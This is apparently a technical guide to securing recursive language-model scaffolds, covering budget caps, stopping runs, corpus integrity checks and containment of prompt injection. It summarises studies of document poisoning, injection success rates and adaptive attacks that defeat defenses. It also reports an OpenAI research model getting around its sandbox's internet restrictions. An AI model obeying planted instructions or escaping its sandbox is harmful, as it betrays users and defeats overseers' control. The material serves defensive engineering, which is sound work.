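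Attackers without a key can also drain a budget by giving the agent material that makes it do more work. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool server that draws agents into long chains of calls while still returning the right answer. The attack raised the cost per query by up to 658 times, and standard filters and monitors seldom noticed it. A budget cap still works because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, moved uncontrolled consumption from tenth place to sixth in its 2026 list for LLM applications. OWASP warns that many long sessions can together cost hundreds of dollars even when each request stays within its limit.

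An RLM without outside tools avoids these particular attacks. Truncating printed output at 10,000 characters also limits the hostile text that can enter the root model's history to about 2,500 tokens per turn. The scaffold doesn't truncate sub-call prompts this way, so sub-calls still need the money cap.

A run that hits its cap fails, so a cap that is too tight can disrupt legitimate work just as an attack would. In the experiments with malicious tools by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, attacked sessions cost up to $3.40, while the most expensive normal session cost $0.025. A cap of $0.10 is four times the cost of that normal session, but it was too tight for many of the 24 longer tasks in a separate test. Only 13 succeeded under a fixed $0.10 cap, against 22 when the software released more money as the task made progress.

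A recursive scaffold could adopt this idea by releasing the budget in installments, say $1 at a time, and checking before each one that the run has processed new documents since the last. A run that was rebuilding the same list for the fifth time would not get another installment. Nobody seems to have tested this on an RLM, and some useful work, such as comparing results already gathered, touches no new documents. The full cap should therefore remain the upper limit.

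### Why a cap can fail to hold

Some software can enforce a money cap only if the provider reports what each call cost. fast-rlm's *Configuration* page says that OpenRouter, a service that forwards calls to many providers, reports this figure, but OpenAI and most others don't. Without it, the library can't enforce its money cap and shows the cost as "Unknown". The page recommends token caps instead, since providers always return token counts. A broker can also calculate the cost by multiplying those counts by prices from its own list. If a model isn't on the list, the broker should refuse the call, because treating an unknown price as zero would exempt that model from the cap.

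Many models produce reasoning tokens that the user pays for but never sees. According to Khan, the usual limit on reply length doesn't always cover these tokens, so a call can cost more than the budget reserved for it. Providers offer separate settings for reasoning effort or reasoning tokens, and the reserved budget should cover the most reasoning those settings allow. The prompt can also affect how much a model reasons. SC Media quotes an example in which one added sentence, asking the model to question its reasoning from every angle, makes it use far more reasoning than the question needs.

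**Retries and canceled calls.** Each retry needs its own reservation and must be counted as a separate call. Khan also notes that a reply canceled before it finishes may never return a token count, so the broker should charge it at the maximum until the provider's bill shows a lower figure.

Comparing the broker's total with the provider's invoice each month would catch most of these errors, but only after the money has been spent. The team should compare them daily during the first weeks.

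### Time limits

The run needs its own deadline as well as a time limit on each call, because 300 sequential calls with a two-minute limit can take ten hours. The broker should give each call either the normal limit or the time left in the run, whichever is shorter. Children should share the root's deadline, because giving each child a fresh clock would let the total time multiply, as the number of calls would without the shared call counter.

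The broker should measure elapsed time, outside the sandbox, and never pause the timer. Operating systems commonly offer limits on processor time, but code uses almost none while it waits for a reply. Code that makes 300 sub-calls of ten seconds each waits for 50 minutes but may use only a second or two of processor time. If a developer pauses the turn's timer during sub-calls so that a slow model doesn't interrupt good code, an endless loop of sub-calls never times out. A separate limit on processor time is still useful against loops that compute without calling anything.

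### Which caps the libraries have

The RLM library's client documentation lists limits on turns and depth, but none on money, tokens, time or errors. The client returns a summary of token use, but only after the run ends. Pull request 84, a proposed change in the library's public repository, adds `max_budget`, `max_tokens`, `max_timeout` and `max_errors`, all off by default. A team should check whether its installed version accepts these limits and, if so, set them.

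| Cap | RLM library | DSPy | fast-rlm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | `max_budget` in pull request 84, off | No setting | `max_money_spent`, $1 |
| Tokens | `max_tokens` in pull request 84, off | No setting | 200,000 in prompts, 50,000 in replies |
| Time per run | `max_timeout` in pull request 84, off | No setting | No setting |
| Errors | `max_errors` in pull request 84, off | No setting | No setting |

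The entries for DSPy refer to the arguments of its RLM class. Only fast-rlm enables money and token caps by default, and its default values suit small jobs. A sub-call with 500,000 characters uses about 125,000 prompt tokens, so a second such call would exceed the token cap. The money cap adds up the costs that the provider reports after each call, so it can detect an overshoot only after the money is spent. These settings are useful as a second layer behind the broker's reservations.

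### Stopping a run

Somebody may need to stop a run before it reaches any cap, for example because the code is probing the network or the corpus turns out to contain the wrong client's files. Killing the root process is not enough, because children may be running in other sandboxes and dozens of calls may be waiting in a queue. The order of the steps matters:

1. **Block new calls.** The broker marks the run as stopped and refuses every request from it. If this came later, code that catches errors would replace each canceled call with a new one.
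2. **Cancel queued calls** and release their reservations.
3. **Cancel calls in progress.** The provider may finish and charge for them anyway, so their reservations stay until the true cost is known.
4. **Stop the children.** The broker keeps a list of every REPL in the run and revokes all their tokens, so that no child can carry on without its parent.
5. **Destroy every sandbox** from outside, and confirm that each one is gone.

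The team may want to copy out the logs and partial results before the last step. It should label those results as incomplete, since a stopped run may have left relevant documents unread.

OpenAI built a much larger system on the same principle after it was slow to stop a run. In September 2026, one of its research models found a way around the internet restrictions in its sandbox. A person acknowledged the monitor's alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes the new system, which halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

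Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the system denies all requests. Control Room covers OpenAI's research work, including training, evaluation and data processing, while the systems that serve customers have their own way to take a model down.

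The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. At the rate of Mandiant's accounting agent, 35 seconds would cost about $490 and two and a half hours about $125,000. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that a job's process may keep running after the halt, without access to the model. In a recursive scaffold, that process could still be deleting files or copying data, which is why the sandboxes have to be shut down as well.

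A single team's broker handles far fewer requests than OpenAI's research systems, so it can look up a run's status before every call without a cache. When a run is stopped, the broker can then refuse new calls at once, and the reservations show the most that calls still in progress can cost. If the broker crashes, code in the sandbox can't reach a model because it has no other route. The sandbox would stay open, so its host needs to enforce a maximum lifetime.

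The team can test all of this without spending anything by using the stub models from the earlier tests. To test the money cap, the team sets the limit to $3, gives every call a maximum price of $0.40 and has the code attempt 20 calls at once. The stub should receive exactly seven before any of them settles, and no more after that if each reports the full $0.40 or no usage. To test the stop order, someone gives it while calls are waiting at depth 2. The stub should receive no further requests, and a minute later the host should list no sandboxes from that run.

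## Checking the corpus before a run

A run can stay within its sandbox and budget and still answer from the wrong documents. Corpus "integrity" can mean that nobody has changed the documents, that none are missing, or that their contents are true, and each of these needs its own checks. A forged invoice keeps the same hash as long as nobody changes it, and a folder of 990 genuine contracts passes every test for tampering even if it should hold 1,000.

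| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each document | Nobody has changed it since the team hashed it | Whether it was right at that point |
| Signature on the manifest | Who approved the list, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the list is complete |
| Comparison with an independent list | Which documents are missing or extra | Whether the contents are true |
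| Parsing report | Which files yielded little or no text | Whether the text matches the page |
| Reading a random sample | Roughly how common a fault is | Rare faults |
| Comparison with another source | Whether that source supports a claim | Whether both repeat the same mistake |

To check that the corpus is complete, the team needs a list made independently of the upload folder, such as the company's contract register, or a series of invoice numbers that should have no gaps. A manifest built from the folder will match it even if documents are missing.

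No software check can establish whether a document is true. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency issued the guidance *AI Data Security* with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but warns that they don't show on their own whether the content is true.

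### Turning files into text

The software should first record where each file came from, when it arrived and which account delivered it. It has to get these details from the delivery system, because anyone can type any author's name into a document.

A parser then turns each file into plain text. Parsers are complicated programs that open untrusted files, so they should run in their own sandbox, with no network access and with limits on memory and time. Parsing each file separately keeps one bad file from stopping the whole batch. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) tried 25 unusual PDFs on LM Studio, an application for running models locally, and three made it time out.

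Even when parsing succeeds, the extracted text may differ from the page. A PDF stores the instructions for drawing characters separately from the information programs use to extract them, and the two may not match. In one of Liu and Ming's examples, a reader sees "SAFE" while some parsers return "FRAUD". Other files hide text off the page or make parsers return two columns in the wrong order. Each of the 16 PDF programs they tested produced altered or hidden text for at least nine of the 25 files, and PyPDF, a common Python library, did so for 20. Seven commercial AI services each passed 12 to 21 of the mismatches on to the model.

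The most thorough defense is to render each page as an image and read it with optical character recognition (OCR). In Liu and Ming's test, this took more than 20 seconds per PDF, or about 23 days for 100,000 files on one machine. Their scanner looks only for the structures that cause mismatches and took under 0.3 seconds per file, or about eight hours for the same corpus. It flagged at most 10% of ordinary academic papers, mostly because of harmless font problems. A team can therefore scan everything and use OCR only on the flagged files, which would take under three days. The scanner's rules caught all 25 known mismatches, but Liu and Ming wrote the rules for those mismatches, so this is weak evidence that the scanner would catch new ones.

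Long files need a separate test. Google's Gemini web app resisted all 25 mismatches in files of up to 80 pages but let 21 through in a 120-page file, probably because it switched from reading images to reading extracted text.

The next step is to find files that parsed badly. A 40-page scan that yields 60 characters has no usable text layer, and a PDF without its end marker may be an interrupted download. The software should compare the number of pages with the number that produced text, and flag files with very few characters per page. A file that fails should stay in the manifest with the status "unreadable", because if the parser skips it, later steps have no record of it.

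### Invisible characters and duplicates

Text can also contain invisible characters. A zero-width space inside "dinengdeng" would have kept a search for that term from finding the pageant article, because Python's `find` looks for an exact match. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes a similar gap in web pages, where HTML comments don't appear on the displayed page but remain in the raw text that a model receives. Hidden text may carry instructions as well as false facts, which is another reason to remove it early.

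*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through web content, includes two optional cleaning steps before indexing. One neutralizes hidden and off-screen markup. The other applies NFKC, a Unicode standard that replaces variant forms of a character with a common one, and strips control characters. In Python, the character cleaning amounts to this:

```python
import unicodedata

def clean(text):
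    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)
    return "".join(c for c in text if c in "\n\r\t\f"
                   or unicodedata.category(c) not in ("Cc", "Cf"))
```

Normalizing the corpus with NFKC and removing invisible characters makes searches more reliable, but it can damage the text. NFKC turns 10² into 102, which matters in an engineering report, and removing invisible characters can misspell words in languages such as Persian, which use them in ordinary spelling. NFKC also doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", so look-alike letters need a separate check. The team should keep the original text next to the cleaned version.

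Duplicates distort counts and waste sub-calls, and two copies of one report can look like two sources that agree. Identical hashes reveal exact copies. For near-copies, the software can split each text into overlapping runs of five words and measure how many runs two documents share. But deleting near-copies automatically is dangerous. If two 10,000-word contracts differ only in one word of the price, that word affects five of the 9,996 runs in each, and the documents share 99.9% of all their runs. The software might then delete the contract in force. It should instead keep both and label them as a group, so that the choice of version can depend on the question.

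### Signing and loading a snapshot

Once the text is ready, the software hashes each document and writes its entry in the manifest. An entry might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "id": "contract-0412",
  "source": "contract archive, export of 2 December 2026",
  "bytes": 184220,
  "file_sha256": "9f2c...",
  "text_sha256": "41be...",
  "parser": "parser name and version",
  "pages": 12,
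  "status": "ok",
  "near_copy_of": "contract-0377"
}
```

The corpus check needs a hash of each file's extracted text as well as a hash of the file itself, because the same file can yield different text. Liu and Ming could tell all 16 PDF programs apart by the text each one extracted from a single four-page file. A parser update could therefore change the text that models read without changing any file's hash.

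Hashes alone catch accidental changes more reliably than deliberate ones, because an attacker who can replace a document and edit the manifest can also replace the hash. A digital signature on the manifest makes this tampering detectable if the signing key is kept away from both the ingestion machine and the scaffold. The team then freezes the texts and signed manifest together as a snapshot with a version number, and adds new documents only in the next version.

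NSA and its partners recommend much the same. They advise keeping a signed, append-only record of every change to the data, so that no single party can alter it unnoticed. Hashes should protect data in storage and in transit. The original version should be signed, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. An organization should also sign a dataset when receiving it, store lasting changes as new entries, and check the database's certificate before each training run. If that check fails, they advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

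Much of this advice concerns training data, but these steps work equally well for documents that a model only reads. Some of the other advice doesn't apply to those documents. For example, adding good data to outnumber the bad helps only during training, according to the guidance.

The guidance also helps teams whose corpus is a list of web links. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what links to it return, and for one large image dataset, $60 was enough to buy effective control. The remedy is to store a hash with each item when it is added to the list and discard any download that doesn't match. A scaffold should also load the stored text, so that a run doesn't depend on working links.

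A trusted loader outside the sandbox should verify the corpus when loading it. It checks the signature, hashes the exact text it is about to place in `context`, and compares the hashes and the number of documents with the manifest. The loader also needs the expected version, because an old snapshot still has a valid signature. To test the loader, the team can change one character, remove a document, add one, and supply an old snapshot. The loader should refuse to start each time.

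### Proving that one document belongs

Checking a single document against an ordinary manifest requires the whole manifest. For a million documents, the hashes alone take 32 megabytes, and the file names may be confidential. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes it possible to check a document without the whole manifest.

To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The team signs only this last hash, called the root. A million documents need 20 rounds of pairing, because $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ places are too few and $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ are enough. The software fills the empty places with a fixed value.

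The proof for one document consists of the neighboring hash at each of the 20 levels, or 640 bytes in all. The loader combines the document's hash with these neighbors, one level at a time, and compares the result with the signed root:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

def belongs(document, position, neighbors, root):
    h = sha256(b"\x00" + document).digest()
    for n in neighbors:                       # 20 for a million documents
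        pair = h + n if position % 2 == 0 else n + h
        h = sha256(b"\x01" + pair).digest()
        position //= 2
    return h == root
```

The leading bytes 0 and 1 distinguish documents from pairs, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as a document. Changing the document, its position or any neighbor gives a different root.

Hash trees are useful at depth 2 and above, where a child may receive only one document from a large corpus. With 1,000 documents, the full list of hashes takes 32 kilobytes, so a tree isn't worth the added complexity. Like any hash, a hash-tree proof doesn't show whether a document's contents are true.

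### What a random sample can find

People can't read a million documents, but they can read some. If a share $p$ of the documents is bad and a reviewer checks $n$ at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, the chance of drawing a clean sample is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A clean sample of 3,000 is therefore good evidence that fewer than one document in 1,000 is bad. A corpus of a million could still contain nearly 1,000 bad documents.

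Random sampling works well for faults that software repeats, such as a parser that drops every table, but less well for faults that cluster. If one supplier provided 500 of the million documents, a random sample of 3,000 contains one or two of them on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. Sampling each source separately ensures that some documents from every supplier are checked.

The method is almost useless against an attacker who plants a single document, because the sample has only a 0.3% chance of including it. Reviewers would have to read 950,000 documents for a 95% chance of coming across it, and they would still have to recognize it as false.

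### How much one false document can do

Most of the evidence on planted documents comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search index picks a few documents and a model answers from them. Early attacks planted several documents per question. *TRIS* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, a 2025 attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five.

Newer attacks need only one planted document per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, wrote documents that present a false answer as an update. Each document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities who supposedly agree. They planted one document for each of 300 questions from three datasets, and four small models gave the false answer 61% to 91% of the time. The rates would probably be lower in a large corpus. For one dataset, the index held about 120 genuine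 passages instead of the full 2.7 million, so the planted documents had little competition.

*DRNOISE* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens with agents that search repeatedly. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer that no single record states, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking summary that named a wrong one. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without it. Further tests with GPT-5.4 show where the errors came from:

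| What GPT-5.4 worked with | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Search, no false summary | 81 |
| Search, with the false summary | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify | 28 |
| The same, with instructions to check summaries against records | 64 to 67 |
| All the records and the false summary, without search | 91 |
| All the records, without search | 100 |

With the false summary in the corpus, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. It had some of the true evidence in every task but often stopped searching before it had enough.

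A scaffold that reads everything loses the protection of a search that misses planted documents. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), for example, a different search method completely stopped one kind of attack by keeping the planted documents out of the results. But the scaffold also reads the true records, and the 91 correct answers suggest that a model can usually resolve the conflict when it sees all the evidence together.

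That result is encouraging, but an RLM rarely works under those conditions. The tasks averaged only 16 or 17 records, all in one prompt, while an RLM spreads its documents over many sub-calls. The sub-call that reads the false summary may receive nothing that contradicts it, so the root model has to detect the conflict among the replies. If the root model starts with a keyword search, as GPT-5 did in the pageant run, a document that states the answer directly is the most likely to end the search early. When the task is to compute a total, there may be no conflict to detect, since a fake invoice only changes the sum. None of these studies tested an RLM, so the size of the effect on RLMs is unknown.

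False material may also do more harm when it arrives late in a run. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents in the search results of agents that write long reports. One document raised the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, and five raised it only to 58.3%. When the false material arrived just before the agent wrote its report, the share was 85.5%, about twice as high as when it arrived earlier. In an RLM, a large batch of sub-calls often returns just before the final answer, which leaves little time to check the results.

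Checking documents one at a time before the run might catch some of this. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all labeled misleading, yet the research agents still adopted the documents' conclusions. Because of that selection, the result doesn't show how many false documents such a check would miss. Web search is also little help with a company's internal records.

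The most practical protection is to limit who can add documents, and to give each sub-call the document's source from the manifest along with its text. The source label can't come from the document itself, because an attacker can easily choose a credible one. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer in 84% of the tasks it had previously solved when the claim appeared in a trade review, 83% when it appeared in an official audit report, and 54% when it appeared in an anonymous forum post. The manifest can also mark which documents are original records and which are summaries, so the model can check one against the other. The instructions that raised the score to 64 and 67 relied on this distinction, although the researchers wrote them knowing what the attack looked like.

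### Changes during a run

A verified corpus can change as soon as the model's code starts running, because `context` remains writable. A line such as `context = context[:100]`, which a model might write to try something on a small sample, leaves only 100 documents for every later turn. Sorting the list does subtler damage, because "document 6" then refers to a different article.

Storing the documents in a tuple, a Python list that code can't modify, prevents accidental sorting or deletion, but code can still assign something else to the name `context`. The scaffold can reload the variable from the read-only copy before each turn, which is quick for a few hundred megabytes. Comparing hashes inside the REPL is weaker, since hostile code could also alter the comparison. In a stricter design, code sends the broker a document's number and specifies a passage, and the broker inserts the text from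 the snapshot. Models then lose some freedom in writing prompts, but no sub-call can receive an altered document without the broker detecting it. The broker's log would also help measure coverage after the run.

Saved sessions carry old documents into new runs. In the RLM library, the `persistent=True` setting keeps numbered copies of the context and history and reuses them for later questions, according to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*. A session saved before the team withdraws a document may therefore still contain it. Each session should record its snapshot version, and the scaffold should discard the session when that version changes. Deleting saved notes without cleaning the corpus isn't enough either. Leong (2026) found in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* that some models without access to their stored memory rebuilt a planted instruction from the documents.

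Cached sub-answers cause the same problem, but it is harder to see. To save money, a broker may store each reply and reuse it when the same request comes again. If it looks up replies by document name, a renewed contract with the old file name will get last year's answer. The broker should instead use a hash of the whole prompt together with the model's name and settings, so that any change in the text triggers a new call. Users with different access rights need separate caches, or one user could receive an answer drawn from another's documents. When the team withdraws a false document, it is safest to clear the whole cache, because later prompts may have included replies based on that document.

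## Containing instructions hidden in documents

A document can match its hash, come from a known supplier and still contain a planted instruction, for example to leave out a competitor's bid. Such an instruction is meant to change what the model does, rather than mislead it about a subject as a planted false fact would. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model receives its task and its documents as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the instructions in the task from those in the documents.

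*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection attacks, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about ten per million pages. A company's own archive probably contains fewer, unless somebody is targeting it. According to the survey, researchers broadly agree that the problem is "not solvable, only containable", and OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly. A team should therefore assume that some planted instructions will work and limit what they can do.

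### How one sentence spreads

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 letters from suppliers, one of them contains a planted instruction, and the root model writes this code:

```python
notes = llm_query_batched(["Summarize this letter:\n" + d for d in context])

print(notes[412])
report = llm_query("Combine these notes:\n" + "\n".join(notes))
plan = rlm_query("Work out how to respond to this:\n" + notes[412])
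```

The first statement joins the request and each letter into a single string. The functions that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab describe to their root model accept each prompt only as a single string, so only the wording separates the task from the document. The model that reads letter 412 may follow the instruction and return whatever the attacker wanted, or it may ignore the instruction but quote it in an accurate summary. Either way, `notes` now contains hostile text alongside 999 ordinary summaries.

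From there the text can reach a model in three ways. The `print` call puts it in the root model's history, where it can influence all the code that model writes afterwards. In Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's setup, the root model can see up to 20,000 characters of output from each piece of code, which is several pages. The call that builds `report` sends the text to another model without the root model ever seeing it, and one letter can then change the run's conclusions about all the others. The last call makes the text part of the task for a child with its own REPL, which can write and run code in response. Code can also act on the text directly, for instance with a condition such as `if "approved" in notes[412]`.

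An ordinary agent loads documents into the same context it uses to choose its next action, so a planted instruction can lead directly to a tool call. An RLM's root model is better protected because it receives much less raw text. In the pageant run, GPT-5 received only short snippets from 1,000 documents.

However, a scaffold uses many more model calls to read documents than a single agent does. If each hostile passage has an independent 1% chance of working on the model that reads it, the chance that at least one works is about 5% for an agent that reads five and about 40% for a scaffold that reads 50.

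The root model may also trust the replies too much, since they look like the output of its own program. Damianakis and Psounis summarize model vendors' published rules on whose instructions a model should follow. Under those rules, messages from sub-agents have no authority, just like web pages and retrieved documents, but `notes` contains no reminder of this for the root model.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab left guardrails to later work. No study published since appears to have tested prompt injection against an RLM, so the evidence comes from related systems.

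### How often models follow planted instructions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which used agents that delegate to other agents. It adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with 35 attack goals. A lead agent passed the work to between two and four specialist agents. Each model faced 949 attacks, delivered as instructions planted in tool outputs.

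With no defense beyond the models' own training, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The rate was also low against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 2.1%, but that model completed only 28% of the tasks without an attack, so it may have been too weak to follow the attacker's instructions. Newer models seem to resist these attacks better, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as immunity, since adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model covered by large-scale tests.

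Planted text can also affect the code a model writes, which is a concern when the root model's main output is code. In *Hidden in the Comments* (October 2026), Munir, Quinzan and Roberts tested ten open-weight code models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 small web programs, each containing a comment with a request for something insecure, and 700 ordinary Python tasks. Automatic checkers found a weakness of at least medium severity in 77.4% to 92.3% of the web programs, depending on the model, and in 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary tasks. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

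The gap overstates the effect of the comments. Every web program handled user input at a point where a weakness is easy to introduce, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for one. The prompt also told the models to complete the parts that the comments marked, so following a comment was the assigned task, whereas a root model that obeys a supplier's letter departs from its task. The study shows that small code models will write insecure code on request, but it is weak evidence about how a frontier model would treat an instruction found in a document.

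The study's screening results are more useful to a team that plans to scan each turn's code before running it. The best single checker, a small language model, missed about 30% of the weak programs, and Bandit, a conventional code analyzer, missed nearly 80%. All three checkers together still missed more than a fifth.

### Marking text as data, and detecting attacks

A simple defense is to mark the untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything inside the marks as data. Another is to run a detector over each document and block whatever looks like an instruction. Both can work well against known attacks but fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

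Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety training. Their attackers revised each attempt according to how the previous ones had done. Some attacks were automated, with one model rewriting the most promising attempts, and more than 500 people also took part in a competition. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows how six approaches to prompt injection held up:

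| Defense | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate detector | 71% |
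| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The success rates for adapted attacks come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show which defense is stronger. Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported similar results in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where their attacks got past each of eight agent defenses more than half the time.

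Marking fails because the model can still ignore the marks, and a planted instruction can look like a necessary step in the user's own task. In a recursive scaffold, the marks are also lost at the first sub-call. Letter 412 is marked, but the summary in `notes` isn't, so the broker would have to mark every reply again. Detection is hard because many successful attacks look harmless out of context, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text.

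Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers many attempts and, in the automated attacks on detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. Someone who sends one letter to a company gets no such feedback, but the common RLM libraries are open source, so an attacker can practice on a copy until an attack works. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using as one layer of defense, since they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

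In *CodeSentinel*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked their own detector, which examines code before a model reads it and removes suspicious comments, strings, names and decoy passages from the model's copy. In part of the analysis, the detector neutralizes a passage and measures how much a small local model's prediction changes. It cut attack success against three commercial models from 18–27% to 6–8%.

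Its detection score fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when attackers made a planted passage less conspicuous by adjusting the code around it, and to 0.62 when they repeated the passage in several places. Cheng and colleagues call this score F1 in the text and AUROC in the table. It is probably AUROC, because they report an AUROC of 0.82 elsewhere. On that scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so 0.62 is closer to guessing than to reliable detection. The cleaning also lowered the pass rate on one set of ordinary programming problems by about six percentage points.

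### A recursive scaffold as the detector

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes RLM-JB, which uses the scaffold itself as a detector. It is designed to find attacks that are hidden in long inputs, encoded, or spread across several passages. RLM-JB first normalizes the text and decodes anything that looks encoded. It then splits the text into overlapping chunks, has a separate model judge each one, and combines the judgments, so that two chunks that look harmless alone can count as an attack together.

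Shavit ran 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts with each of three models:

| Model doing the screening | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The design is plausible, since splitting the text guarantees that some model processes every part. The results don't show that it would protect a document scaffold. The main test used jailbreak-style attacks, and Shavit leaves instructions planted in documents to future work. No attacker adapted to the detector. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, so they may be easier to recognize as harmless than real letters. Shavit also reports that RLM-JB caught every attack in a collection of newer injections, but doesn't give the number of attacks.

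It is also uncertain how much the recursion contributes. Shavit reports that GPT-5.2 on its own caught 59.57% of attacks, but no whole number of cases out of 400 gives that percentage, so the comparison probably used a different sample. Shavit also reports a false alarm rate of 1.67% and perfect precision for GPT-5.2 on its own. These figures cannot both be correct, because any false alarm lowers precision.

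Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. In a million web pages with ten planted instructions, a 2% false alarm rate would flag about 20,000 harmless pages. Dropping every flagged page would leave gaps in the corpus, and it would also let attackers keep a document out of the answer by adding a suspicious sentence to it. Flagged documents should stay in the manifest, and the scaffold should read them only through the restricted sub-calls described next.

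The RLM-JB detector can take up to three times as long as direct screening, and its models also read the hostile text. If those models' explanations reach the root model as free text, an attack on the detector can spread as it does in any other recursive scaffold.

### Sub-calls that can only answer

A more dependable approach is to assume that the model reading a hostile document will try to obey its instructions, and to give that model no tools for carrying them out. A plain sub-call already meets this condition because it can only return text, so the worst it can do is return a bad string.

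*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a pattern that fits RLMs well. A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a yes or no, for example on whether it is an invoice, and software collects the results. Instructions hidden in a file can then do little more than cause it to be counted as an invoice, and an attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice.

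Reading each document in a separate sub-call matters as much as withholding tools from those sub-calls. The earlier advice to put 100 items in each sub-call saves money, but it lets one hostile item change the labels of the other 99. Reading 1,000 letters one at a time takes 1,000 sub-calls instead of ten. As a compromise, a team can put several documents in one sub-call if they all come from the same supplier.

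The answer must also have a fixed form. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the model that reads untrusted text pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a preset list to the model that chooses actions. Their shopping agent, for example, reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10. They also built agents for scheduling and fixing software bugs, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all three.

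For the letters, the broker could offer a function that returns one of six labels:

```python
LABELS = ("price", "delivery", "quality", "contract", "payment", "other")

def ask_label(question, document_id):
    raw = send_to_model(question + snapshot[document_id])
    reply = raw.strip().lower()
    return reply if reply in LABELS else "no valid label"
```

If text planted in letter 412 makes the model return a sentence, that sentence won't match any label in the list, so the root model's code receives only "no valid label". The planted text never reaches the root model, another sub-call or a child.

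Three details decide whether this works:

- **The check runs in the broker.** If it ran in the REPL, the root model could forget it or print the raw reply while looking for a bug.
- **The error message is fixed.** A helpful message that quoted the invalid reply would deliver the sentence after all.
- **The list exists before any model reads a document.** If the root model built the labels from earlier replies, a hostile letter could supply a label of its own.

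Numbers need limits too, because a number with hundreds of digits can encode a paragraph. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to stop anyone from spelling out a message with a long series of permitted values.

The letter can still get the wrong label. Suppose the user asks how many suppliers announced price increases, and letter 412 announces one but instructs the model to answer "delivery". The broker accepts the reply because it is valid, and each such letter lowers the count by one. A fixed type offers no protection against misleading input, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from the attacks they try to prevent. The harm depends on how the label is used. In this example only the count is wrong, but if the label "payment" automatically starts a bank transfer, a mislabelled letter can move money.

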